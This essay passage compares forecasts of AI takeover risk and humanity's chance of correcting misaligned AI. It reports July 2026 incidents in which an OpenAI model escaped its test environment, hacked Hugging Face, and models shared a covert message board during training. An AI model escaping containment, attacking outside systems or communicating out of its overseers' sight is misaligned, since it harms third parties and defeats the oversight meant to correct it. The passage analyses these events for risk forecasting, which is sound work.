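| Estimate | What has already happened | What people have to do | Chance they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Misaligned AI has done over $1 trillion of damage | Stop it before nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% |
| Robins, 2025 | A misaligned AGI has emerged | Identify it and stop it from taking over | 80% |
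| Robins, 2026 | The same | The same | 70% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | AI could seize power and no alignment method has worked | Catch it misbehaving, shut it down and ban such systems worldwide until alignment is solved | 40% |

Carlsmith and the blogger both estimate a 40% chance of failure, but for different situations. The blogger's stage begins earlier, possibly before any serious harm, when correction should be easier. Success is also harder to achieve, because the ban has to hold until researchers solve alignment. Carlsmith would count an AI that tries to take over but is too weak among the 60% of cases in which humanity keeps control, whereas the blogger counts it separately. Counting it as Carlsmith would lowers the blogger's chance of failure to 32%.

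Robins is far more pessimistic than either, perhaps partly because he writes about stopping a rogue superintelligence, while a much less capable system could do a trillion dollars of damage. His figure also covers the whole period after a misaligned AGI emerges. The nearest equivalent in Carlsmith's 2021 numbers is the 26% chance that, if alignment is hard, AI both does that much damage and goes on to disempower humanity.

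Harms accused the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy, much as Soares had objected to Carlsmith's method. Harms showed that splitting a question into stages can exaggerate a danger as well as understate it. Someone who considers each of the next hundred years separately, and gives each a 99% chance of passing without disaster, will conclude that disaster is 63% likely. Harms also thought the blogger had left out other routes to catastrophe, such as a single rogue system with a devastating weapon in a world of mostly safe ones, or a gradual loss of human influence. A gradual loss might never produce a near miss dramatic enough to make people correct the problem.

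*Are we locked into p doom* describes a more ambitious attempt, a probability tree for AI catastrophe that soon had more than a dozen branches. Each branch led to arguments about definitions, such as whether an AI that is merely indifferent to people counts as misaligned. It concludes that this lack of agreement was holding the project back more than the difficulty of the questions. The table above suggests that "stopping" a dangerous AI also needs a careful definition.

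### The incidents of July 2026

Until 2026, forecasters mostly had to use people's reactions to pandemics and nuclear accidents to guess how they would respond to misbehaving AI. In July of that year, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the attack led to the discovery that OpenAI's models had for months had access to what was in effect a shared message board during training. Sentinel, a team of forecasters that tracks global risks, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then found more evidence that their models had been involved in attempted or actual breaches.

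The companies' searches are a small example of a corrective feedback loop, since one failure led people to look for others. But the searches also show how much misbehaviour had gone unnoticed, and people cannot correct what they haven't seen. In this case, they discovered the problem only through an attack on an outside company.

Robins took such incidents as a reason to trust correction more. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, by someone who works for an AI safety organisation, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same attack. The writer had previously put the risk at 5% to 15%, partly because they expected politicians and the public to crack down on AI companies once the danger became real. The writer still expected this, and thought the attack might be the jolt society needed. But they had assumed society would have five to ten years to react, and now thought it might have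 six months to two years, though they gave no new estimate of the risk.

These two reactions are compatible, because Robins was asking whether warnings would come before a catastrophe, and the other writer was asking whether enough time would remain after the warnings. The other writer now saw a serious loss of control as the default outcome if society did not respond strongly, but thought that a strong enough response, or some outside shock, would probably change the course of events. A commenter replied that a serious warning could make matters worse, because a government that sees how powerful AI has become may want even more to get ahead of its rivals.

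The second writer saw Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence as an early sign that politicians were reacting. But the writer no longer trusted the companies, accused OpenAI of disclosing problems only when outsiders forced it to, and concluded that only outside regulation would slow the companies down. If that is right, correction depends on governments finding out about failures that companies would prefer not to disclose.

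### The employees' open letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI progress. More than 1,300 people had signed it by the time the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described it in its newsletter. Robins noted that leaders of all the major companies had signed. In 2025, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

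The letter is fairly good evidence that people inside the industry recognise the danger. In 2021, Aschenbrenner and Soares disagreed about whether society would restrain a profitable technology. In the letter, people with a financial stake in AI asked for help to slow it down. Their support could make it much easier for a government to act after a disaster, because companies would find it harder to claim that the danger was imaginary.

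However, the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, which commits nobody to slowing down now. OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future", as quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The AI Futures Project thought the American government could already require its companies to do so with almost no further preparation. If that is right, the main obstacle within the United States is unwillingness to act, which better tools would do little to change. In July, the same group proposed that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, which is a far larger step than the signatories requested.

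Robins is the only one of these forecasters who uses the letter to justify a new number. He takes it as evidence that insiders were worried, which raises his estimate. He could also have taken it as evidence that correction was more likely, which would have lowered his estimate. When he explains his 30% for correction, he mentions the interest that companies and officials had shown after the incidents, but not the letter.

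Carlsmith's essay on restraint considers two ways a company can also slow down on its own. It can use its lead over rivals to spend more time on safety, though in a close race that lead may be short. Or it can drop out and let others overtake it. The companies that continue would still pose the danger, although the one that dropped out could publish safety research to help them. After a trillion dollars of damage, the developers responsible might have to withdraw systems that their customers depended on and stay out of the race for years. Competitors might meanwhile insist that their own models were safe, and only governments could restrain those companies as well.
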